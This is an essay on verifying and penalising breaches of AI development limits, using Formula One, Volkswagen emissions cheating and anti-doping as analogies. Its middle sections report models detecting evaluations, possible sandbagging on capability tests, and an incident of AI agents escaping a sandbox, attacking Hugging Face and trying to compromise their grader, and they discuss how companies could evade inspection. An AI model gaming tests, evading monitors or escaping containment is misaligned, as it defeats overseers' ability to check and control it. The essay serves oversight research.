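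The weakness was that the FIA counted a processor's theoretical speed. High Power Media's *CFD* gives the example of a chip with six cores (the parts that do the calculating), each running at 3.4 billion cycles per second and doing up to six operations per cycle. Its theoretical peak is 6 × 3.4 × 6 = 122.4 billion operations per second, so a cap of 20 teraflops allows 163 such chips. But airflow programs rarely get near the peak, because the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. If a manufacturer alters the chip so that it loses 25% of its theoretical speed but only 5% of its real speed on airflow, a team can fit more chips under the cap and get 0.95/0.75 = 1.27 times as much real computing.

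In a customer story published by AMD, Simon Williams, who runs aerodynamic software at Mercedes, recalls that around 2012 AMD responded to the limit with a custom processor called Fangio, a standard server chip with restricted arithmetic capacity. He describes it as "pushing the boundaries of the regulations". Other teams kept using outdated equipment. Eric Boullier, McLaren's racing director, complained in 2015 that the limit had pushed engineers to use "some old chips", as reported in RACER's *Windtunnels could become obsolete* (2015). He thought ten-year-old technology was bad for the sport. Autosport's *Windtunnels could become 'obsolete' in F1 if teams update CFD* adds that he favoured a limit based on energy instead.

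The FIA eventually chose a unit based on processor cycles. The current formula is

AUh = (NCU × NSS × CCF) / 3600

where AUh is the number of allocation unit-hours, NCU is the number of processor cores, NSS is the running time in seconds, and CCF is the peak clock speed in gigahertz (billions of cycles per second). A simulation that runs for two hours on 1,000 cores at 3 gigahertz uses 1,000 × 7,200 × 3 / 3,600 = 6,000 unit-hours. The champion's allowance of 4.2 million would cover 700 such simulations in a testing period. To try all 1,400 of its permitted shapes, it would have to average one hour each. (The rulebook also describes a unit-hour as one core running for an hour, but by the formula that is true only at 1 gigahertz.)

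The count no longer includes the number of operations a chip can theoretically do in each cycle, so teams gain nothing by reducing that number. They still choose hardware to suit the rule, but they now benefit from chips that do more real work per cycle. Mercedes tested several suppliers' processors on its own airflow software before choosing, according to Autosport's *How F1's level playing field rules have impacted computer chip choices*. By its own figures, it gained 20% in performance.

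Other clauses rule out particular tricks. A team can't declare a clock speed below the manufacturer's standard figure, or move part of the calculation to processors it hasn't declared. It can only use types of computer that are available to every other team. Graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel and are the usual chips for AI, are banned until 2028. When the FIA allows them, it will have to decide how their cores compare with ordinary ones, and the teams will look for any mistake to exploit.

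The cap also covers only the computing used to solve the airflow equations. The rulebook classes machine learning on simulation results as part of a restricted simulation, but the computing for it doesn't count towards the 4.2 million. High Power Media described teams searching old runs for useful information and tuning their programs to need less computing. A cap on AI training compute would encourage the same shift towards efficiency.

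### Records, inspections and the tenfold cut

Each team must report its testing to the FIA within 14 days of the end of each period. It must take a time-stamped photograph of the model at the start of every wind-tunnel run, so that an inspector can check what was in the tunnel. It must also keep the exact digital surface used in each simulation for 24 months, along with enough data to trace which results came from which shape. Independent inspectors visit "from time to time". Engine manufacturers face stricter rules and must record activity on their test benches with FIA-approved equipment and software, and photograph each bench every ten minutes.

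Most of this evidence comes from the team itself. It is still useful because a false report would have to match the photographs, stored shapes and computer logs, and several people would probably have to know about the lie. The inspections are less reassuring because the FIA publishes no minimum frequency for them. If a team set up a second, undeclared computer, the declared computer's records would not show it.

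When a team exceeds a testing limit, the FIA reduces its later allowance by at least ten times the excess. A team that makes 325 wind-tunnel runs when its limit is 320 loses 50 runs and gets 270 in the next period. Since the team keeps what it learned from the extra five runs, a tenfold penalty deters it if the chance of being caught is at least 10% and a run is worth as much next period as it is now. The second condition can fail just before a major change in the car rules, when an early discovery may be worth far more than a run two months later.

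### The cost cap and Red Bull's breach

Since 2021, Formula One has also limited each team's total spending. The limit was $145 million in the first year, before adjustments. It covers most spending on the car's performance, including the computers used for airflow simulation. It excludes pay for drivers and the three highest-paid other staff, marketing and various smaller items.

Teams submit their accounts after each year ends, and the FIA's Cost Cap Administration reviews them. The deadline for the 2021 accounts was 31 March 2022. Williams missed it, admitted this and paid a $25,000 fine, according to Formula 1's *Timeline how the FIA cost cap story unfolded*. When the review ended in October, the FIA issued certificates of compliance to seven of the ten teams. It found that Aston Martin had broken the rules on procedure and that Red Bull had broken the rules on both procedure and spending.

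Red Bull had reported costs of £114,293,000, under its adjusted cap of £118,036,000. The reviewers found £5,607,000 that it had wrongly left out or adjusted, under 13 headings that included catering, bonuses, travel and unused parts. The corrected total was £119,900,000, £1,864,000 or 1.6% over the cap. Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty* also includes the FIA's acknowledgement that Red Bull had mishandled a tax credit of £1,431,348 to its own disadvantage. If Red Bull had treated the credit correctly, the overspend would have been £432,652, or 0.37%.

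The two sides settled the case with an accepted breach agreement, in which a team admits the breach, accepts the agreed penalty and gives up its right to appeal. Red Bull paid $7 million, roughly three times the larger overspend figure and fourteen times the smaller. It also lost 10% of its aerodynamic testing allowance for twelve months. This cut a champion's allowance from 70% of the standard amount to 63%, which at the current limits is a drop from 224 wind-tunnel runs per period to 202.

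Many rivals thought Red Bull's penalty was too light. Before the settlement, Zak Brown, who runs McLaren, had written to the FIA's president that a financial breach "constitutes cheating", as quoted in BreakingNews.ie's *Red Bull fined more than 6million over breach of F1 financial rules* (2022). He had asked for a 20% cut in testing and a lower spending cap the following year. Ferrari's racing director, Laurent Mekies, objected that the FIA had not lowered Red Bull's cap, so the team could spend the money it saved on testing on something else, such as making the car lighter. A full hearing could in principle have taken away championship points from 2021, when Max Verstappen beat Lewis Hamilton to the title in the last race. Red Bull's team principal, Christian Horner, called the cut in testing draconian and estimated that it would slow the car by between a quarter and half a second a lap.

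The FIA said it offered Red Bull a settlement because the complicated rules were in their first full year, the team had cooperated, the overspend was at the low end of the "minor" band (under 5%), and there was no evidence of bad faith or concealment. Like anti-doping officials, the FIA didn't need to prove intent to establish a breach, but it considered intent when setting the penalty.

Red Bull then won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, while most of the testing cut was in force. Red Bull had designed much of that car before the cut began, and a team with a big enough lead can lose some tests and still win, so the results don't prove the penalty was trivial. They do show that a penalty on future research may take a long time to affect results. Red Bull also benefited from the timing, because the FIA announced the breach more than nine months after the end of the season in which it happened, and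 one day after Verstappen won his second title. A similar delay in AI could be longer than the lead Amodei thinks separates American developers.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

The FIA measures inputs, whereas regulators of car exhaust measure a result. For decades they did this in a laboratory. A technician put the car's driving wheels on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds while instruments analysed the exhaust. Every manufacturer faced the same test, which made the results easy to compare, but the test was also easy for a car's software to recognise.

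Volkswagen's diesel cars could reduce their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. But doing so thoroughly used more fuel or more of a cleaning fluid and wore out some parts faster. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, the car's wheels turn on rollers and its speed follows the official schedule, but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a setting that made them much less effective. Under American law, such software is a defeat device.

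Researchers exposed this by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, wanted to show Europeans that diesel cars built to stricter American standards were clean in everyday driving. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three cars. In 2013 they put portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 and drove them on ordinary roads. The BMW mostly met the standard. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, although both Volkswagens had passed in a California laboratory.

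The ICCT published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulator tested them again and still found high emissions. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the next year, the company admitted using software to cheat the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the cars' emissions were up to 40 times the limit. About 480,000 cars in the United States had the cheating software, and about 11 million worldwide. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. The first of these cars were from the 2009 model year, so the official test had missed them for about six years.

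Within a week of announcing the case, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under conditions drivers could normally expect to meet, and that it would not disclose those conditions in advance. The European Union had already been preparing a road test, which it made compulsory for new models from September 2017. At first a diesel car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, so a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre became 168. The multiple later fell to 1.43. Another EU law, in force since September 2020, lets the European Commission test cars already on the market and fine the manufacturer up to €30,000 for each one that breaks the rules.

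A car's software may be able to detect a road test too. European road tests must stay within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and the instruments are mounted on the back of the car. Roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing traffic are less precise, but they produce no such signs for the software to detect.

### When an AI model recognises an evaluation

Safety tests of AI models have a similar problem. A tester gives the model a made-up task, perhaps with an opportunity to cheat, and records what it does. If the model detects that the task is made up and behaves differently as a result, the test is poor evidence of how it behaves in real use.

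There is decent evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges. The *International AI Safety Report*, by a large international group of experts, stated in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

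Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' chains of thought often mentioned that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests.

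The size of the error depends on two numbers. Let h be the share of tests that the model recognises, and f the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. In the worst case, it misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it. Then the rate of misbehaviour in tests, as a fraction of the rate in real use, is

(1 − h)/(1 − f).

Let h be the probability that a car's software detects a test, and f the probability that it wrongly classifies road driving as a test. If h is 0.8 and f is 0.3, the tests show 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, of the true rate of violations. Volkswagen's software came close to h = 1 and f = 0, so laboratory tests found almost nothing, and repeating the same test thousands of times would not have helped. Regulators gain when h falls, but also when f rises, because the car then runs clean more often on the road.

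Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch on purpose, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. An honest developer could therefore report a reassuring but wrong result. A rule that required proof of intent would not cover this case, or accidental training on the chain of thought.

The problem affects some of the proposed AI restrictions more than others. A ceiling on capability depends heavily on tests that the model itself takes, and a model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately score below its real ability. The developer would have little reason to complain, since a low score would let it continue. Waiting periods and compute caps depend on records of what the company did, which the model's behaviour in a test doesn't change. The company can still mislead an auditor whose visit it expects. For that reason, sport keeps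 the time of a test secret, and an assessor who is in the building every day is harder to fool than one who comes once a year.

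## Detecting a breach inside an AI company

An inspector at an AI company has to find out whether the company's reported work follows the rules and whether it is doing work it hasn't reported. The second job is usually harder, because a company can keep honest records of one training run while running another elsewhere. Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2025) organize their working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, around this distinction. They look for ways governments could check on each other, as do Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Both papers assume that the cheater has a state's resources. A private company has fewer ways to hide, so a method that fails against a government might still work against a company, if the method has been built.

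### Chip and data-centre accounting

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, so an obvious step is to count them. Inspectors would visit each data centre, compare the chips with the company's declaration and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if the inspectors had access. They favour tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a hidden building may be hard to find. The count would not include smuggled chips.

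Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, it does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. Dividing the total operations in a training run by that figure gives the number of chips needed to finish the run in 90 days.

| Training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Time needed with 161,000 chips |
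|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 161,000 | 90 days |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,600 | 22 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 26 minutes |

A company with 161,000 chips can do the smallest forbidden run, 10^23 FLOP, in under half an hour. Counting the chips would not reveal the run, so inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. In compute accounting, the company keeps a register of its jobs, and inspectors verify the entries and then calculate whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. With 161,000 chips over 90 days, 1% of the chip-hours is enough for a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and 0.02% is enough for one of 10^23. Breakdowns and restarts alone would probably leave more than 0.02% of the chip-hours unexplained.

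A company can also register the jobs it ran accurately but overstate how long they took. If it reports 100 hours for a job its chips finish in 80, it can use them for something else during the other 20. Baker, Kulp and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a given job could run as an unsolved research problem.

Compute accounting could therefore be used to enforce a cap of about 10^26 FLOP, since a company would have to hide the work of 32,000 chips for 90 days to break it. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 3,200 chips for the same period. That is near the bottom of the range that Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider, thousands of chips running for several months. Inspectors could not tell a forbidden run well below that size from ordinary work. Distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work on the same model, makes even the higher cap harder to enforce. About 32 sites with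 5,000 chips each could do the largest run in the table, so inspectors might have to cover fairly small data centres.

Breaking a waiting period takes much less computing. A model needs about two operations per weight to produce a token, so one with 200 billion weights needs 4 × 10^11. In 90 days, 32 chips supply 10^23 FLOP, enough for the model to write 250 billion tokens of code and analysis, or 25 billion if generating text used the chips only a tenth as efficiently as training does. Chip counts also can't show how a company scored its model's reasoning, how capable the model is, or how much of the research AI did.

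### Power use and satellite images

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the three runs in the table need about 225 megawatts, 2.2 megawatts and 45 kilowatts. Satellite photographs can show the substation and cooling equipment of a 225-megawatt site, but the smallest run would fit in an ordinary server room. Such photographs are already available and can be taken without anyone's permission. They show roughly how much computing a site could do, but not what the computing is used for, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger evidence.

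Meters inside the building could show more, because different jobs draw power in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined cheat could make those patterns hard to interpret, but they think temporary access to the company's code would help, since inspectors could then record the power patterns of known jobs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues would use the meters for a simpler check of whether the reported jobs add up to the total computing the site must have done. Ordinary power meters exist, but this check also needs tamper-proof enclosures and a reliable way to convert power readings into amounts of computing. Researchers were still working on both in 2025.

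### Reports from the chips themselves

A chip could also report on its own activity. Secure boot allows it to start only software with an approved signature. Confidential Computing, available on some Nvidia chips, isolates a program so that even the machine's owner cannot look inside it, and lets an outsider confirm which program is running. Together, these features could produce a log of what each chip had done. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think this log could be the most transparent evidence of any kind. But the inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer, and the company might have to replace older chips.

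Chips could report their location too. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could put it in a device near the server while the chip ran on another continent.

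Other designs add hardware around the chip. A network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange, and inspectors compare it with the work the company declared. Scher and Thiergart also describe a limit on bandwidth. Each group of 128 chips would keep fast internal connections but have only a slow connection to the outside, enough to send text to users. Training across several groups takes far more bandwidth. For a model with 200 billion weights, a single exchange of one two-byte adjustment per weight is 400 gigabytes. Developers can compress these exchanges, so the limit would need a wide margin. The limit would let inspectors rule out a large training run without seeing any code, but it would not enforce a waiting period, because a model writing code for its successor sends out only text.

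In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could take less than two years to design and test one version of the tamper-resistant processors that Aarne and Petrie favour, and could then fit it to existing chips. A year later Baker, Kulp and colleagues warned that, without much more research, a cheat could probably get around both the chip features and the added devices. A 2026 report by the think tank IFP still recommends basic steps such as a consortium of government and industry to prototype verification tools, testbeds for the hardware, prize competitions and a first fully verifiable data centre. Chip-level evidence is therefore still mostly a plan, although some of the security features it would use are already common.

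### Training records that inspectors can rerun

During training, a company can save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used between saves. It can then calculate a hash of each record, which is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the record. The company signs the hashes and deposits them with an inspector, who can't learn anything about the records' contents from them. Later, the inspector picks a few segments of the training at random, repeats each one from its starting weights, and checks whether the result matches the next saved weights.

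Suppose the company divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 20 of them. An inspector who reruns 50 segments has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false one, and an inspector who reruns 150 has about a 95% chance. Even rerunning 50 means repeating 5% of the work, which for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy 8,000 chips for 90 days.

A successful rerun is good evidence that the declared data and code produced the declared model. For the rule on chains of thought, the records would include the scoring program, so an inspector could look for a reward that depended on the reasoning. The signature proves only that nobody changed the record after depositing it. A company could leave a whole run out of the records, or prepare data that passes the rerun while concealing what it is for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues don't yet know how to detect such data reliably. Chips also round slightly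 differently depending on the order in which they do a calculation, so an honest rerun may not match exactly, and the inspector has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

Developers already keep much of this material for their own use, but inspectors would need a data centre to run it in. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust with such secrets "a tall order".

### Interviews and whistleblowers

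Interviews and reports from staff can in principle reveal a breach of any limit, such as a hidden training run or the use of a new model during its waiting period, even when chips and records show no sign of it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, because they don't need new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are to the company. If 100 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If only ten know, it is below 10%. This calculation treats their decisions as independent, which tends to overstate the chance of a report, because colleagues who share a project and own stock in the company may all stay quiet for the same reasons.

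Staff also have to believe they can safely report a breach. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with an outside investigation of the company, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders. Mowshowitz warns in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* of a chilling effect, whether or not the firings were justified. IFP wants Congress to legislate whistleblower protections for work on automated AI research. Testimony also needs support from other evidence, as it did in doping cases.

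### Tests of the finished model

According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions before release since GPT-4. Outside teams tested GPT-5 for abilities including working alone for long periods, deceiving people, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. The tests for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went beyond products to the participating companies' most capable internal models. The companies gave METR access to these models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which confidential details could appear in the public report.

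If a model passes a difficult test, it has at least the ability the test requires. Failure proves much less, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or the model may have held back. Tests are therefore better evidence that a model has crossed a capability ceiling than that it hasn't. They provide little evidence of how the company trained the model, when staff first used it or who did the research.

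The testers must also know that they have the right model, since a company could give them a weaker version. Scher and Thiergart suggested running the test in a sealed part of the chip that can confirm the model's code and weights match those the company has deployed. They expected minimal versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips would be secure enough against a hostile state.

### What embedded evaluators have been able to see

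With the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September, embedded evaluators could combine the other kinds of evidence. They could read a training log, ask the engineer who wrote it to explain an entry, and test the resulting model.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network), according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and company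 practices. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Only METR has this much freedom at Anthropic, which is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

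On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four AI safety organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the task. The list includes source code, training data, saved versions of models, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each agreement covers less than the full list.

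| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own controls and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports; restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; a second, broader assessment still under negotiation |
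| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI decides requests for more access; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI approves the staff who take part, but Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain its own limits as an essential part of the agreement.

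Critics focused on limits to the assessors' access. Apollo's team may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before continuing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. A company spokesperson replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

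Mowshowitz's objection matters more for a shared restriction. He notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor who studies how models behave could work on site for months without learning that a team had broken a waiting period. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what enforcement requires because METR may report on the company's practices, but for a shared restriction, METR or a similar organization would also need the same access at every company.

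### METR's six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer had already given some idea of what investigators can learn from internal records. In July about 1,200 AI agents, copies of OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity test, escaped the closed environment meant to contain them. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of the agents then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the program that was grading them.

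OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They initially got two days on site, and further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In its August report, METR still found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that they seemed to want mainly to understand how the grading worked, rather than to steal the answers. An outsider who tested the finished model could hardly have learned this, because it required the agents' messages and reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

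At one minute per message, three people would need about 49 eight-hour days to read 70,000 messages. The team therefore had to "heavily delegate" its analysis to other AI agents, and acknowledged in its report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

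The investigators also knew which incident to look for. Someone checking a shared restriction would often have to search ordinary records for a breach that might not exist. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If that is right, an investigation of one incident could be accurate and still miss most of the problem. METR's experience is fairly strong evidence that investigators with internal access can explain a known incident, but much weaker evidence that a few visitors would discover an unknown one.

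### Which evidence suits which limit

The ratings below assume that each method works as its designers intend, which has not yet been shown for chip reports and rerun records. "Good" means the evidence could often settle whether a breach occurred, "partial" means it would help but leave a large gap, and "little" means a company could break the limit without affecting the evidence.

| Evidence | No reward for chain of thought | Waiting period | Compute cap | Capability ceiling | Limit on AI's share of research |
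|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre accounting | Little | Little | Good for large runs | Little | Little |
| Power use and satellite images | Little | Little | Partial | Little | Little |
| Reports from chips | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial | Little |
| Rerun training records | Good for declared runs | Little | Good for declared runs | Little | Little |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
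| Tests of the finished model | Little | Little | Little | Partial | Little |
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Good | Good | Good | Partial | Partial |

Reports from chips get only a partial rating for the waiting period because they might show that a new model was running but not whether it was doing permitted safety research. For a capability ceiling, chip reports could confirm which model the testers had examined. Embedded evaluators could read the scoring program and the logs of who used a new model and when. They are less able to check AI's share of research because, even with full access, there is no agreed way to measure it.

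The compute cap is the only limit for which outsiders could get strong evidence mainly from hardware. Checking the others depends heavily on access to a company's records and staff. Companies could grant that access now, whereas the most ambitious hardware will take years to develop.

### Keeping secrets from the inspector

Companies have a reasonable objection to this access, because an inspector who can check a training run can also learn how to copy it, and evaluators who work for several developers could carry ideas between them. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. Before the October announcement, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

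The technical replies try to let inspectors check compliance without seeing the underlying data. A sealed program that both sides have approved could examine training records and report only whether the run exceeded the cap. The location check reveals only a chip's general area, and a power meter does not access the model. But a device attached to a company's most valuable machines is also a new way to attack them, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues want all parties to vet such devices extensively and restrict what they can do.

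Contracts are a cruder protection, but companies can use them today. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works under binding agreements, and that even METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects can't see its material. Anthropic withholds model architecture because it fears leaks, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the question really requires it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols that include a secure on-site workplace, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

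To enforce a shared restriction, rivals need to know whether a company broke it, but they don't need to know how its model works. Redactions that hide a training method but leave in the finding on compliance would therefore do little harm to enforcement. A ban on publishing anything about internal-only models would do much more harm, because a company that broke a waiting period would probably do so with a model it had not released. Under terms like Transluce's, an evaluator who found such a breach could report it to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but couldn't tell OpenAI's competitors.

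## What a penalty must do, and which penalties exist

Suppose an evaluator proves that a developer used a new model to build its successor during the waiting period. The penalty should take away what the developer gained and be large enough to deter others. It should also stop the developer from doing the same thing again, at least for a while, and reassure the companies that kept the limit, which will otherwise doubt that complying was worthwhile.

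A single measure rarely does all of this. Making a thief return a bicycle removes his gain, but if the police catch only one thief in five, stealing bicycles is still profitable. A secret fine might deter the company that pays it, but its rivals would not know about it.

### Bans, disqualification and deals

Anti-doping uses several measures for these jobs. WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021) is in force until the end of 2026. According to Sport Integrity Australia, WADA approved a new edition on 5 December 2025, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

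An athlete who tests positive at a competition loses her result there, along with any medal and prize money. She normally also loses any later results from the day she gave the sample. This takes away only part of the gain from doping, because her earlier wins that season usually stand unless the anti-doping agency can show that she was already doping.

Bans deter athletes and keep offenders out. For a steroid the ban is four years, or two if the athlete shows that she didn't dope intentionally. For "specified substances", which are more likely to have an innocent explanation, the agency must prove intent to get a four-year ban. Aggravating circumstances can add as much as two more years. For a second offence, the panel chooses a ban between two figures: the first ban plus the normal ban for the new offence, and twice that normal ban. An athlete who has served two years and then commits a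 four-year offence gets between six and eight years. Coaches and doctors who give athletes drugs face bans of four years to life, because WADA wants them punished more harshly than the athletes who test positive.

Athletes can get shorter bans by helping investigators. If an athlete's information exposes someone else, an agency can suspend up to three-quarters of her ban, reducing four years to one. In exceptional cases WADA can waive the ban altogether. These discounts can be worth giving because they raise the chance of catching other dopers. If informants raise it from 20% to 40%, the penalty needed to deter an athlete who also forfeits her gain when caught falls from 4 times the gain to 1.5 times.

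Under the current World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who faces a ban of at least four years can get one year off by admitting the charge within 20 days. The 2027 edition extends this to a 25% reduction for bans of any length, according to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*. The 2027 edition also allows a reduction of up to 15% for valuable information that doesn't identify another offender, such as how the athlete avoided detection.

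In anti-doping, three missed tests or filing failures in a year bring a two-year ban, which a panel can reduce to one year if the athlete was less at fault. An athlete who expects to fail a steroid test would rather miss it, even if it's her third miss, because a positive result could bring a four-year ban. Deliberate evasion is a separate offence that also usually carries four years, but the agency has to prove that she evaded the test on purpose. A regime for AI would have the same weakness if the penalty for refusing to show records were lighter than the penalty for the breach those records would reveal.

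Hearings take time, so agencies suspend athletes provisionally after a positive test for a more serious drug. The 2021 edition required them to do this "promptly", but WADA says they often took a long time. From January they must do it when they first notify the athlete. They can lift the suspension if, for example, contamination looks likely.

WADA can also act against national bodies by sending formal notice of the breach and the proposed consequences, which can include restrictions on the national flag and anthem at events. The body can avoid these consequences by correcting the problem before the Court of Arbitration for Sport makes its final decision. In 2019 WADA banned Russia from international competitions for four years over state-sponsored doping, as Stanford Law School's essay recounts. The court halved the ban, and many Russian athletes still competed under the name of the Russian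 Olympic Committee. The 2027 edition adds guidance that authorities should consider excluding athletes only if their participation would threaten the integrity or fairness of an event. Authorities should first look for a way to let athletes show that their national body's breach hasn't affected them.

Anti-doping agencies must normally publish the outcome of each case, which helps to reassure honest competitors, but this reassurance has limits when many competitors cheat. The philosopher John William Devine notes in *Trust, Competition, and Preventive Justice* (2025) that cycling's governing body did not reassign Armstrong's Tour titles because doping had been so widespread among the riders behind him.

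### Strict liability and the innocent athlete

Under the Code's strict liability, even an athlete who unknowingly ate contaminated meat has broken the rules. She loses her result whatever the cause, since the drug may have helped her anyway, but the length of her ban depends on her fault. If she proves she had none, she gets no ban.

Very few athletes prove this. Between 2021 and 2024, WADA reviewed roughly 3,000 cases a year, and on average fewer than 19 a year, or about 0.6%, ended in a finding of no fault. Sabotage by a competitor could qualify if the athlete had taken all due care. Sabotage by her spouse or coach, a mislabelled supplement, or a mistake by her own doctor wouldn't, although each might shorten the ban.

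The low figure could mean that innocent athletes rarely test positive, or that they can rarely prove where the drug came from because the meal is gone by the time the laboratory reports a result.

Under the 2021 edition of the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who blames contamination has to show that the drug came from a contaminated product and that she wasn't significantly at fault. Her penalty is then anything from a reprimand to a two-year ban. The 2027 edition extends this to other sources, such as intimate contact with someone who had taken the drug. It also cuts the ban from four years to two for an athlete who can't identify the source, if reliable scientific evidence shows that her result is incompatible with intentional doping. An athlete like Shelby Houlihan, who blamed a pork burrito for her positive test, might be able to use this rule.

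WADA defends the system by arguing that many athletes who did dope also claim contamination, either as a legal defence or to protect their reputation. If agencies had to prove intent, those athletes would be much harder to convict. That is a good reason not to require intent for a breach, but a weaker reason to ban someone for two years when the evidence suggests she didn't mean to dope.

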